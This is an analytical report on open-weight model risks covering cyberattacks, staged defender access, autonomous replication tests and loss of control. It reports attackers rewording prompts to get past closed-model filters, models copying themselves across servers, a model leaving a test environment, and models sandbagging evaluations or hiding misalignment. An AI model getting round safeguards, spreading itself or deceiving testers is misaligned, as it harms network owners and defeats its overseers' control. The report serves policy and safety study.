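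The clearest evidence about where the models ran comes from Amazon, and it points to online services. Between October 3 and November 5, Amazon's decoy computers captured records from ARTEX agents that were stealing the digital keys customers use to pay for AI services. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for model requests, which they used to find more keys. This campaign did not need downloaded weights. Some of the stolen keys may have paid for open-weight models that other companies host, but Amazon's account does not confirm this.

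An attacker who worked without ARTEX had much less success. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who set DeepSeek to find and attack targets without human intervention. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign covered 460 targets and compromised three systems. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an automatically written summary, adds that Western AI services refused the offensive tasks. That would explain why the hacker chose DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether they used the company's service or a copy of the weights.

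In another campaign, attackers used an AI agent against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, and gained control of administrator accounts within three to four days of installing it. Help Net Security, citing the Russian security company Kaspersky, does not name the model behind the agent, so the case is not evidence for or against restricting open-weight models.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has studied Chinese state-affiliated groups over a longer period. In August 2026 it reported that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware, according to NDTV. AI may not have caused the increase, since governments can order more attacks for other reasons. TeamT5 had scripts and logs from hackers' use of DeepSeek, though it could not always identify the model. It said that hackers liked DeepSeek because it performed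 well, was cheap to run, had weak safeguards and could be customised. Their interest in customisation suggests that some groups ran their own copies, but the findings do not show where the model ran.

TeamT5 had found no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights only at the end of July, so attackers had little time to adopt them. But if TeamT5 is right about the cost, the strongest open-weight model may not do the most harm. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests but cost far less, and attackers seem to choose models by price.

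### Closed models in recorded attacks

Criminals and spies also use closed models. According to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. Some of the Chinese hackers who prefer DeepSeek have also used closed models. NDTV reports that one group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company after getting past its safeguards, and that a small seller of hacking tools used ChatGPT for help while attacking a Western think tank. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

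Documented cases probably overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models, because developers of closed models can detect misuse and publish what they find, while nobody monitors a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Security companies can fill part of this gap because they investigate attacks from the victim's side, and the ARTEX cases they reported in October and November heavily involved Chinese models. Most of those reports came after RUSI's commentary, so the balance between open and closed models may have changed. The security companies' evidence is also biased, because it comes from attackers careless enough to leave records.

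None of this evidence shows that AI now hacks without people. Rohit Nambiar, a researcher on a Google report about ARTEX, told iTnews that his team had no evidence of fully autonomous attacks, and described the attackers in the report as unsophisticated. Most of the attacks with DeepSeek therefore depended on a person who wanted to cause harm.

The records provide much weaker evidence about marginal risk. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private but offered the same models online with the same weak safeguards, attackers who used its service would have lost nothing. Those who ran their own copies would have had to move to the service, where DeepSeek could see their activity. Published weights would matter more if DeepSeek tightened its safeguards or banned suspicious customers, because attackers could then switch to a private copy. The share of recorded attacks that depend on open weights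 may therefore be small today and grow as online services improve their safeguards. Similarly, attackers still use copies of ARTEX, whose developer took down the original code in October after reports of abuse.

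## Cyber offence: do attackers or defenders gain more from open weights

Hackers and the organisations they attack can download the same models. Open weights therefore make cyberattacks worse overall only if they help attackers more than defenders.

### Why a software flaw differs from a pathogen

A software company can repair a flaw in days or weeks and send the repair, called a patch, to all its customers at once. Nobody can protect people from a new biological virus that quickly. A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the program. The company has an advantage because it holds the source code and can search it for flaws before releasing the software.

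Attackers have advantages too. They need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch and persuade users to install it. A patch also shows a careful reader where the flaw was, so its release may put people who have not yet installed it in more danger.

Most cyberattacks cause financial losses before they threaten lives. A company can restore its files from backups and replace stolen passwords, and a government that sees losses mounting usually has time to act. Espionage is harder to undo because nobody can take back stolen secrets.

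These differences are smallest for systems that people rarely update or cannot switch off. According to Verizon's 2025 data breach report, as quoted by ASIS International, hospitals are a favourite target of criminals who lock up data for ransom, because the need for records in an emergency adds to the pressure to pay. Power and water companies often run control equipment for decades, and updating it can mean stopping a plant. Even ordinary organisations are slow to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and Verizon's researchers found that they fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year. An attack on a hospital or a water plant can kill people, so for these systems the comparison with biology is closer.

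### The defenders' argument

The main statement of the case that defenders gain more from open weights is an open letter of July 24, 2026, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations a day later. The signatories include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI signed after the letter came out, and Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

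The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also expect many independent teams to find and fix more flaws than a few companies could. Finally, they warn that relying on a handful of closed providers creates single points of failure. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June supports this last point, since it cut off defenders along with everyone else.

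Defenders can already pay for closed models that are better at security work than any open-weight one. Open weights help them most when a closed model refuses the work, costs too much, or would require them to send secret data to another company.

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, ran into two of these problems in July 2026, when its staff needed to understand more than 17,000 recorded actions after AI agents broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the records to closed models, whose filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send any of the stolen passwords or attack data outside the company. The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and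 Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but says its experience is no argument against safeguards on closed models. The case is limited as evidence against restricting the most capable models, because reading logs did not require the ability to write advanced exploits. A rule that covered only models above GLM-5.2's level would have left Hugging Face with the tool it used. If Anthropic had already approved Hugging Face's staff for security work with fewer filters, they might not have needed an open model, although their data would still have gone to Anthropic.

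David Sacks claimed on X that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A social media post is weak evidence, but his complaint about refusals fits what happened at Hugging Face.

Filters also fail by letting attackers through. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who used the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past these by rewording his requests. A filter has access to the request but not the person's intentions, so it can let through a criminal with a plausible story and block an honest investigator. That reduces the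 security advantage of closed models, though their developers can still check who their customers are.

### Amodei's reply and Lambert's middle view

Dario Amodei answered the letter for Anthropic within days. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but denied that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, but his only example was biological. He was also concerned that published weights are hard to guard or withdraw, which makes misuse harder to stop but does not establish which side gains more.

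Anthropic had made a stronger argument about software two months earlier in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that its newest model had made flaws much easier to find, while people still needed time to check and repair them. It expected software to improve eventually, but only after a dangerous period. It also warned that a similarly capable model without safeguards would make attacks much easier for almost anyone. Under this argument, defenders may gain if they get the model before attackers do, but they lose if both get it on the same day.

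Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, takes a position between the two. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he accepted that cyber abuse might be a red line beyond which publishing weights becomes "morally grey". He welcomed a lag of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models because it gives society time to adapt. He didn't know how much software people could repair in that time, or which flaws they would never fix. He thought it too early to stop progress in open models as a whole.

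Lambert also expected the cost of running large models to limit the number of attackers. He guessed that a model of 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly $10,000 a day. That price limits who can run a private copy, but an attacker can rent a few hours from a company that hosts the model for many customers. AISI's runs with DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a simulated network cost about a dollar each. Cost therefore pushes poorer attackers towards hosting companies, which can close their accounts.

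In July, Lambert (2026) argued in *6 months to live for open models* that if only the United States banned a model, attackers could easily get it elsewhere, while law-abiding American defenders would lose it. He thought only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and he saw none coming soon. He also doubted that closed services were safe, since outsiders had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a few partners. These are good objections to a national ban, but they are weaker against a developer delaying its own release, because even a temporary delay can be useful.

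### Giving defenders the model first

Staged access means giving selected defenders a capable model before others can use it, so that the defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced the best-known example, Project Glasswing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

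Patching was much slower for open-source software, the publicly available code on which much of the internet runs, and much of which volunteers maintain. By May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised the company for withholding the details. Anthropic's update had already addressed part of this criticism by explaining that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

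The backlog was still large in the autumn. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for November 2 listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which the company had reported 5,087 to maintainers. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. Human checking before a report goes out slows the process. The security firms that Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% as real.

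VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, judges the record more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, and neither company explains why this is so far below the dashboard's 629. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting just two. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed the useful ones first.

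Money and staff greatly affect how quickly people fix flaws. Companies that used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that IBM and Red Hat assigned 20,000 engineers and $5 billion to Lightwell, a repair project that has fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java code since June. By contrast, the magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that monthly security messages to the small team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine to 70.

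Anthropic has widened the programme without giving most customers the model itself. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, but TNW points out that credits for using a model help only projects that already have people to do the work.

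### What a three-month head start buys

Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain flaw, and an open-weight model can find it 90 days later. Defenders have the closed model throughout those 90 days, which is also how long security researchers conventionally allow before they publish a flaw.

The example uses two measured figures. The first is Anthropic's average of 14 days to write a patch for a serious flaw. The second is how long organisations take to install patches, which Verizon measured for flaws that attackers were already using. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Suppose also that 20% of organisations never install the patch, an invented figure, and that half of the remaining unpatched organisations do so every 43 days. After 90 days, organisations have had 76 days to install it:

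share still exposed = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5^(76/43) = 0.43

Of 1,000 organisations that use the software, about 435 are still exposed when attackers get the open-weight model. Without the head start, all 1,000 would have been exposed when attackers could first find the flaw. Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Share exposed when attackers get the model |
|---|---|
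| None | 43% |
| Median installation time of 32 days | 35% |
| Head start of 180 days | 26% |
| Every organisation installs the patch eventually | 29% |
| 74% never finish installing it | 82% |
| Nobody has written a patch | 100% |

The 74% comes from Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The figure is pessimistic because a single unpatched machine is enough to count a flaw as not fully fixed, though an attacker may need only that machine.

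How much a head start protects depends mostly on whether a patch exists and what share of organisations never finish patching. A longer head start helps only with systems that someone will repair. If maintainers have patched just 12% of the reported flaws when the open model arrives, the head start protects an average of about 7% of organisations per flaw, instead of the 57% it would protect if every flaw had a patch. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many of Anthropic's reports were recent, many concerned minor flaws and some may have been mistaken, but it shows that finding thousands of flaws early does little good unless someone fixes them.

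The example also suggests that Z.AI's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 was too short to protect many users by itself. If a patch takes 14 days to write, everyone would still be exposed when the weights came out.

Verizon's data shows that organisations were falling behind on fixing flaws even before models began finding them in large numbers. CIS's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before. Attackers therefore have plenty of old, known flaws to use. A model that finds new ones may add little for them until organisations fix the old ones, so publishing it could cause less extra harm than the number of exposed systems suggests.

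### The five premises applied to cyberattacks

The first two premises, ability and intent, hold for routine attacks. Open-weight models can do much of the work, and criminals and governments already use them. Ability is less certain for the most advanced attacks, since Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at writing exploits in July.

The case for restriction is weakest on marginal risk. Many recorded attackers used online services, old weights remain available, and closed models have helped hackers too. Defenders' gains also have to be subtracted from any added damage. If a new open-weight model enabled $4 billion of damage a year that would not otherwise happen, and prevented $1 billion by helping defenders, the net increase would be $3 billion. Nobody has measured either amount. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders do gain, but a single investigation cannot show how much.

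Whether a restriction would work depends on its form. A ban in one country would leave foreign attackers with the weights, as Lambert argued, and the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers whom American law does not bind. Delaying release could work better until another developer publishes an equally capable model, because defenders need time more than permanent secrecy.

A ban would also take private, adaptable models away from everyone, including defenders. A three-month delay would do little harm to an ordinary business, though it could hurt a small developer that depends on being early. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments may divert money and attention from repairing weak systems to controlling models. Uren goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from attackers unwinnable. But a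 delay is valuable because of the repairs made during it, so a government that neglected them would lose most of the benefit.

### A ban, a delay or only testing

The risk of cyberattacks alone does not justify a ban on open weights, but it does justify testing the most capable models before release. It also justifies a delay of a few months for an open-weight model that comes close to the best closed ones at writing exploits or taking over well-defended networks. During the delay, defenders should have access to the model or to what it finds. No published test shows an open-weight model at that level, so as of early December 2026 testing is all the evidence supports for existing models.

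In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against spending political effort on stopping open weights in advance, because criminal hacking does visible damage worth billions and governments will act long before the internet collapses. This is reasonable for theft and fraud, but less so for espionage, which victims may not notice for years, and for hospitals, where the first serious incident could kill people.

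The case for a longer restriction would become much stronger if attackers used downloaded weights to shut down hospitals or a water supply, and investigators found that neither an online service nor an older model would have been enough. A test in which an open-weight model repeatedly took control of a simulated power company, with working defences and security staff watching, would be a useful warning before any such attack. Data on how long hospitals and utilities each take to install patches would help decide how long to delay release. If they take years, a three-month delay will not protect them, and the choice is between withholding the model for much longer and paying to replace the equipment.

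Other findings would weaken the case even for a delay. If investigators recorded where each attacker's model ran and found that almost all attackers used online services, withholding weights would prevent little. It would also prevent little if maintainers cleared most of the reported flaws and organisations installed patches within days, because attackers using a newly published model would then have few unpatched flaws to exploit.

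## Autonomous replication

An AI model that can break into computers might also use them to run copies of itself. Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this ability, divides it into four steps:

- obtain the model's weights;
- obtain the money or computing power to run new copies;
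- install a working copy on another machine;
- keep that copy running when people try to shut it down.

Publishing a model's weights removes the first obstacle to autonomous replication, because an AI agent can download them without having to get past the developer's security. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the agents tested for Palisade Research downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they started on, though nobody had suggested this. An agent would still have to pay for processors or break into other people's computers to run its copies, and keep the copies hidden.

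An agent can also spread without copying the model's weights. The program around the model could copy itself and keep sending requests to an online service, perhaps with stolen keys like those the ARTEX attackers used in October. The company that runs the service could stop every copy by refusing the requests. An agent that carries its own weights cannot be stopped this way, so open weights matter most for copies meant to last.

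### Test results

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 RepliBench evaluations, which test parts of autonomous replication. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines.

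AISI thought that models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all can.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had copied themselves. The weakness of such experiments is that the model doesn't have to break into anything. In later work by the same group, according to Air and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine, so the result shows little beyond an ability to install a copy. Raizada and Chavarria (2025), in *SOCK*, set a harder standard by requiring copies to persist across different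 computing environments, and found that both open-weight and closed models met significant obstacles.

In Palisade's 2026 tests, the model had to break into a server by finding a flaw in a web application and obtaining a password, then copy its weights and software there and start a replica that answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33%). The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in nine of 47 (19%). These rates exclude refusals, which were common for the larger model, but the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

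In a further experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the application stored the server's password, which real applications rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Outside a laboratory, it would have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck.

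*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a test of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, on an isolated network of 33 computers. The worm used an unmodified 2025 open-weight model that fits on one processor to choose each attack. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. Infected machines without a suitable processor sent their model requests to infected machines that had one, so the worm could spread to computers too weak to run the model.

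Every machine in that network had at least one deliberate weakness, and no security software was defending them. Guan and colleagues therefore tested whether a small model could adapt its attacks, but not whether it could find rare targets or evade defenders. Using published warnings, the model exploited three flaws that became public after its training. Organisations that take weeks to install patches would be exposed to such a worm even if it never discovered a flaw itself.

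In the newest result on open weights, Anthropic found in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). This adds a leading open-weight model to the list, but the tests left out some security steps, so, like the earlier tests, they leave doubt about whether the models could do the same in real conditions.

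### A person's choice or the model's

In all the successful tests, a person told the system to spread. Criminals or a government could do the same with a downloaded model. Air and colleagues point out that both already have reasons to use self-spreading software, such as collecting intelligence or evading sanctions. The remedies are the same as for other cyberattacks, including patches, prosecution and checks on who rents computing power. Refusal training does little against an attacker who has the weights.

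A model might also copy itself without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of machines and were under operational pressure. Both findings can be true if models do this only in particular situations, which would make the behaviour easy for a test to miss.

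According to the security company Frontier Security, Kimi K3 left an AISI test environment (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026), but Ding and Anderson add that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Leaving a test environment is not replication, because the model still runs on the testers' computers and they can switch it off.

The remedies for unprompted copying are better training, containment, and monitoring of the machines where the model runs. Open weights make containment and monitoring harder, because thousands of people may run the model, and some will give it broad network access and never check what it does.

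### Running a model with trillions of parameters

The strongest open-weight models are the hardest to hide, because every copy needs a large amount of specialised memory. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes, or nearly one byte per parameter. At the same rate, a model with 2 trillion parameters would take up about 1,950 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone would take:

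1,950 / 80 = 24.4, or at least 25 processors

Air and colleagues give rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the processor that ran the smallest model and $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. The last row of the table uses the same price per H100.

| Model size | Processors needed | Rental cost per copy per day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 | $24–$48 |
| 122 billion parameters | 2 | $120–$192 |
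| 2 trillion parameters | At least 25 | $1,500–$2,400 |

The estimate agrees with Lambert's guess of about 100 H100s for a model with 8 trillion parameters. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the number of processors needed for a 2-trillion-parameter model to 13, usually with some loss of quality. The processors also need fast connections between them, so hacked office computers would be a poor substitute.

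Larger models also take longer to copy. At one gigabit per second, sending 119 gigabytes would take about 16 minutes, and sending 1,950 gigabytes would take more than four hours.

A large model could install a smaller one instead of copying itself. In the Palisade tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set up working copies of Qwen3.5-122B in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse. But the copies had Qwen's abilities, so they would be worse than Opus at making further copies and would lack much of what makes a stronger model dangerous.

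### What hosts could detect or refuse

A system that pays for its own computing power has to rent it from someone. In 2025 the models that AISI tested failed completely at a simple identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity document. AISI expected better image generators to change this, and a human accomplice could pass the check for the model. Cloud companies could still require stronger checks before renting out 25 linked processors, since few customers need so many. Renting a single processor is common, so the same rule would burden many honest customers and be easier to get around.

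A system that steals computing power has to avoid the owner's attention. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual processor use, new programs serving a model and network scans as possible warning signs. The first three are routine at companies that work with AI, so they stand out most on networks that have no reason to run a model. Replication can also outpace detection. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while figures Air and colleagues cite from the security company Mandiant show that the typical organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

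Whether the copies multiply depends on how many new ones each produces before someone removes it:

new copies per copy = suitable machines found per day × success rate × days before removal

Suppose a copy of a model finds one suitable machine a day, succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did against easy targets, and lasts 10 days. It then produces an average of 3.3 new copies, and the population grows. If defenders remove it after two days, or if it lasts 10 days but finds a suitable machine only every fifth day, it produces an average of 0.67 and the population dies out. Nobody has measured how often a model would find suitable machines on the real internet, so it is uncertain whether even models that replicate easily in tests would spread.

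### Nuisance or something worse

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, doubts that these results are very alarming. He told The Guardian that malware has copied itself for decades and that the Palisade test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable.

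His point about size is strong for a model that copies its weights to every machine, but weaker for the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which needed the weights on only some machines. Ordinary malware can also be more than a nuisance. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017 and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Each exploited a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws stopped it. A worm that works out a new attack for each machine would be harder to stop by patching.

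The usual reply to O'Reilly is that the ability is growing quickly. In the Palisade tests, success rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Palisade's simulation of 13,000 replicas in twelve hours is much weaker evidence. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets, that the researchers call it an upper limit, and that defences are improving.

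Forecasts of autonomous replication have been too early. A variant of the *AI 2027* scenario described self-replicating rogue AIs spreading from mid-2026. By early December of that year, no public report appears to have documented a model sustaining itself in this way outside a test. That may be because nobody has seriously tried, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about the next few years.

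### How far the case for withholding goes

The premise that models can replicate themselves holds for weakly defended machines. Nobody hunted for the copies made by the Palisade chain or the worm, so their ability to survive remains largely untested. Malware authors would plausibly use a self-spreading model if it worked better than their present tools, but there is little evidence that a model would spread unprompted.

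Most rules would apply to very large models, whose release adds the least risk of autonomous replication because they are expensive to host and easy to notice. A model that runs on one processor can already spread through a poorly defended network, and its weights are public. The releases that add the most risk may therefore be small, capable models. California's computing threshold and the size condition in China's draft would not cover a model like Qwen3.6-27B. Large releases still contribute indirectly, because developers use them to train smaller models. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk, and said they would add it if such evidence appeared.

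A ban on new open weights would prevent little of what the tests have demonstrated, because existing small models would stay in circulation. It could prevent more if the next generation of small models became much better at hiding and at finding targets, but only if foreign developers also kept those models private. Until then, faster patching and identity checks for large compute rentals address the same danger at a lower cost, whether the models are open or closed.

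The risk of autonomous replication therefore justifies testing models before release, including small ones, but does not by itself justify withholding them. A good test would run for weeks and include defenders who try to remove the copies. If a model kept spreading under those conditions, its developer should withhold the weights. However, Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a category that does not hold up a release.

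## Misalignment and loss of control

In the successful replication tests, a person had told the system to spread. A misaligned model could do harm without being told to, and at worst people could lose control of it.

### How open weights could add to the danger

Misalignment in an open-weight model may become apparent only after release, when the developer can no longer correct every copy. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, one flaw can make them all fail together. The possible flaws they list include an ability to fool monitoring. Casper and colleagues note that open models often go through several rounds of modification in different countries. It may therefore be hard to tell which products contain the flaw.

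The lack of central monitoring matters more when the model may deceive people. A developer that suspects a closed model of deception can search the records of its activity, but someone who runs downloaded weights may keep no records. That person can also build the model into an agent that operates other software, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that this doesn't require the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

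Other developers can use published weights to build better AI. An open-weight model that could do AI research would speed up the work of anyone with enough computing power to run experiments, including teams that take few precautions. If far more capable systems arrived sooner as a result, people would have less time to learn how to control them.

### Greenblatt's argument for publishing

Fear of losing control can also be a reason to publish weights. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, made this case in June 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He worries most about future systems that can do all the mental work people do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of people killed, by a takeover or in other ways, at perhaps 20%. If he is right, a decision that slightly changes this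 later risk can matter more than any harm present models do.

Greenblatt thinks open weights reduce the later risk because they help safety researchers outside the AI companies, who can retrain an open model however they like, study a version that does not refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. He also expects open weights to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would help against takeover and other dangers, such as a group using AI to stage a coup. He counts it as a drawback that open weights also help outside researchers make AI more capable. On balance he thinks the risk falls, probably by enough to outweigh even the 100,000 deaths a year that he expected from AI-assisted biological weapons.

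Greenblatt expects the balance to reverse once models can either speed up AI research significantly or replicate and adapt on their own. For research, he suggests a level of about 1.5 times the normal rate of algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods used to build AI). He does not argue for these levels at length, but they fit his main worry. Weaker models mostly help people prepare for dangerous future systems, but a model past either level could bring those systems about sooner or escape shutdown. He would also oppose releases that revealed major technical advances leading rivals did not already have.

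Greenblatt did not campaign for publishing open weights, because the death toll would be high and the benefit was uncertain. He also advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against it. Even for models above his thresholds, he doubted campaigning against publication was worthwhile, since he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish them.

### The argument without the biological cost

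The small-uplift assumption removes most of the biological deaths from this comparison. For a model below both of Greenblatt's levels, his reasoning amounts to:

net lives saved = T × r − B

- T is the number of deaths he expects from AI takeover and other sources. With 8 billion people alive, his 20% makes T 1.6 billion.
- r is the share of those deaths that publishing the model prevents.
- B is the number of biological deaths that publishing the model causes.

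If B is 100,000, the figure for one year, publication saves lives on balance when r, the reduction in the risk, is above one part in 16,000. If B is 1,000, r need only exceed one part in 1.6 million, and if B is zero, any reduction is enough. Greenblatt's argument therefore gives no reason to restrict open weights below his two levels, and his main reason for not campaigning in favour of them no longer applies there.

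However, the result now depends almost entirely on whether r is positive. If publication raised expected deaths by one part in 16,000, it would cause as many deaths as Greenblatt's original biological estimate gives for one year. He calls the reduction in risk uncertain and says that fully justifying it would depend on "tricky quantitative questions" that he does not work through. Someone who thinks open weights speed up AI development more than they help safety research can use the same formula to argue for restriction.

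Greenblatt thought the benefit would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

### Whether safety research needs the largest models

One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. The reader argued that a developer could therefore preserve most of the benefit by publishing small models and keeping the large ones private. Someone replied in the comments that people do use models with 70 billion parameters, which can come close to the frontier, and will increasingly use somewhat larger ones.

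The best data on the dispute comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a review of about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that 258 of the papers needed access to weights. Most of the models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which supports the objection. But the review covered only eight model families, the newest from April 2024, so it can't show what researchers would do with the much larger open-weight models of 2026. It also covered research in general, not just safety research.

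The review more strongly supports Greenblatt's view that open weights allow work that closed services do not. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt the models and study the answers. Fine-tuning a model or examining its internals mostly required open weights, because closed services offered little access of that kind.

Publishing only small models would let much of this research continue but would not remove the danger, because small models are the cheapest to run in secret and already replicate themselves in simple tests.

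### What testing can miss

Another reader described how a release below Greenblatt's levels could still go wrong. A powerful model might deliberately do badly in the developer's tests so that the developer publishes it, and then start copying itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a research problem and warns that a model that can tell it is being tested may hide dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging) or conceal its misalignment. A developer that mistakenly releases a closed model can still withdraw it.

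Researchers in China and Britain have tried to predict such failures from simpler tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models, ten of them open-weight, on misaligned motives, harmful abilities and evasion of monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a model with strong abilities but few misaligned motives gets a low overall score.

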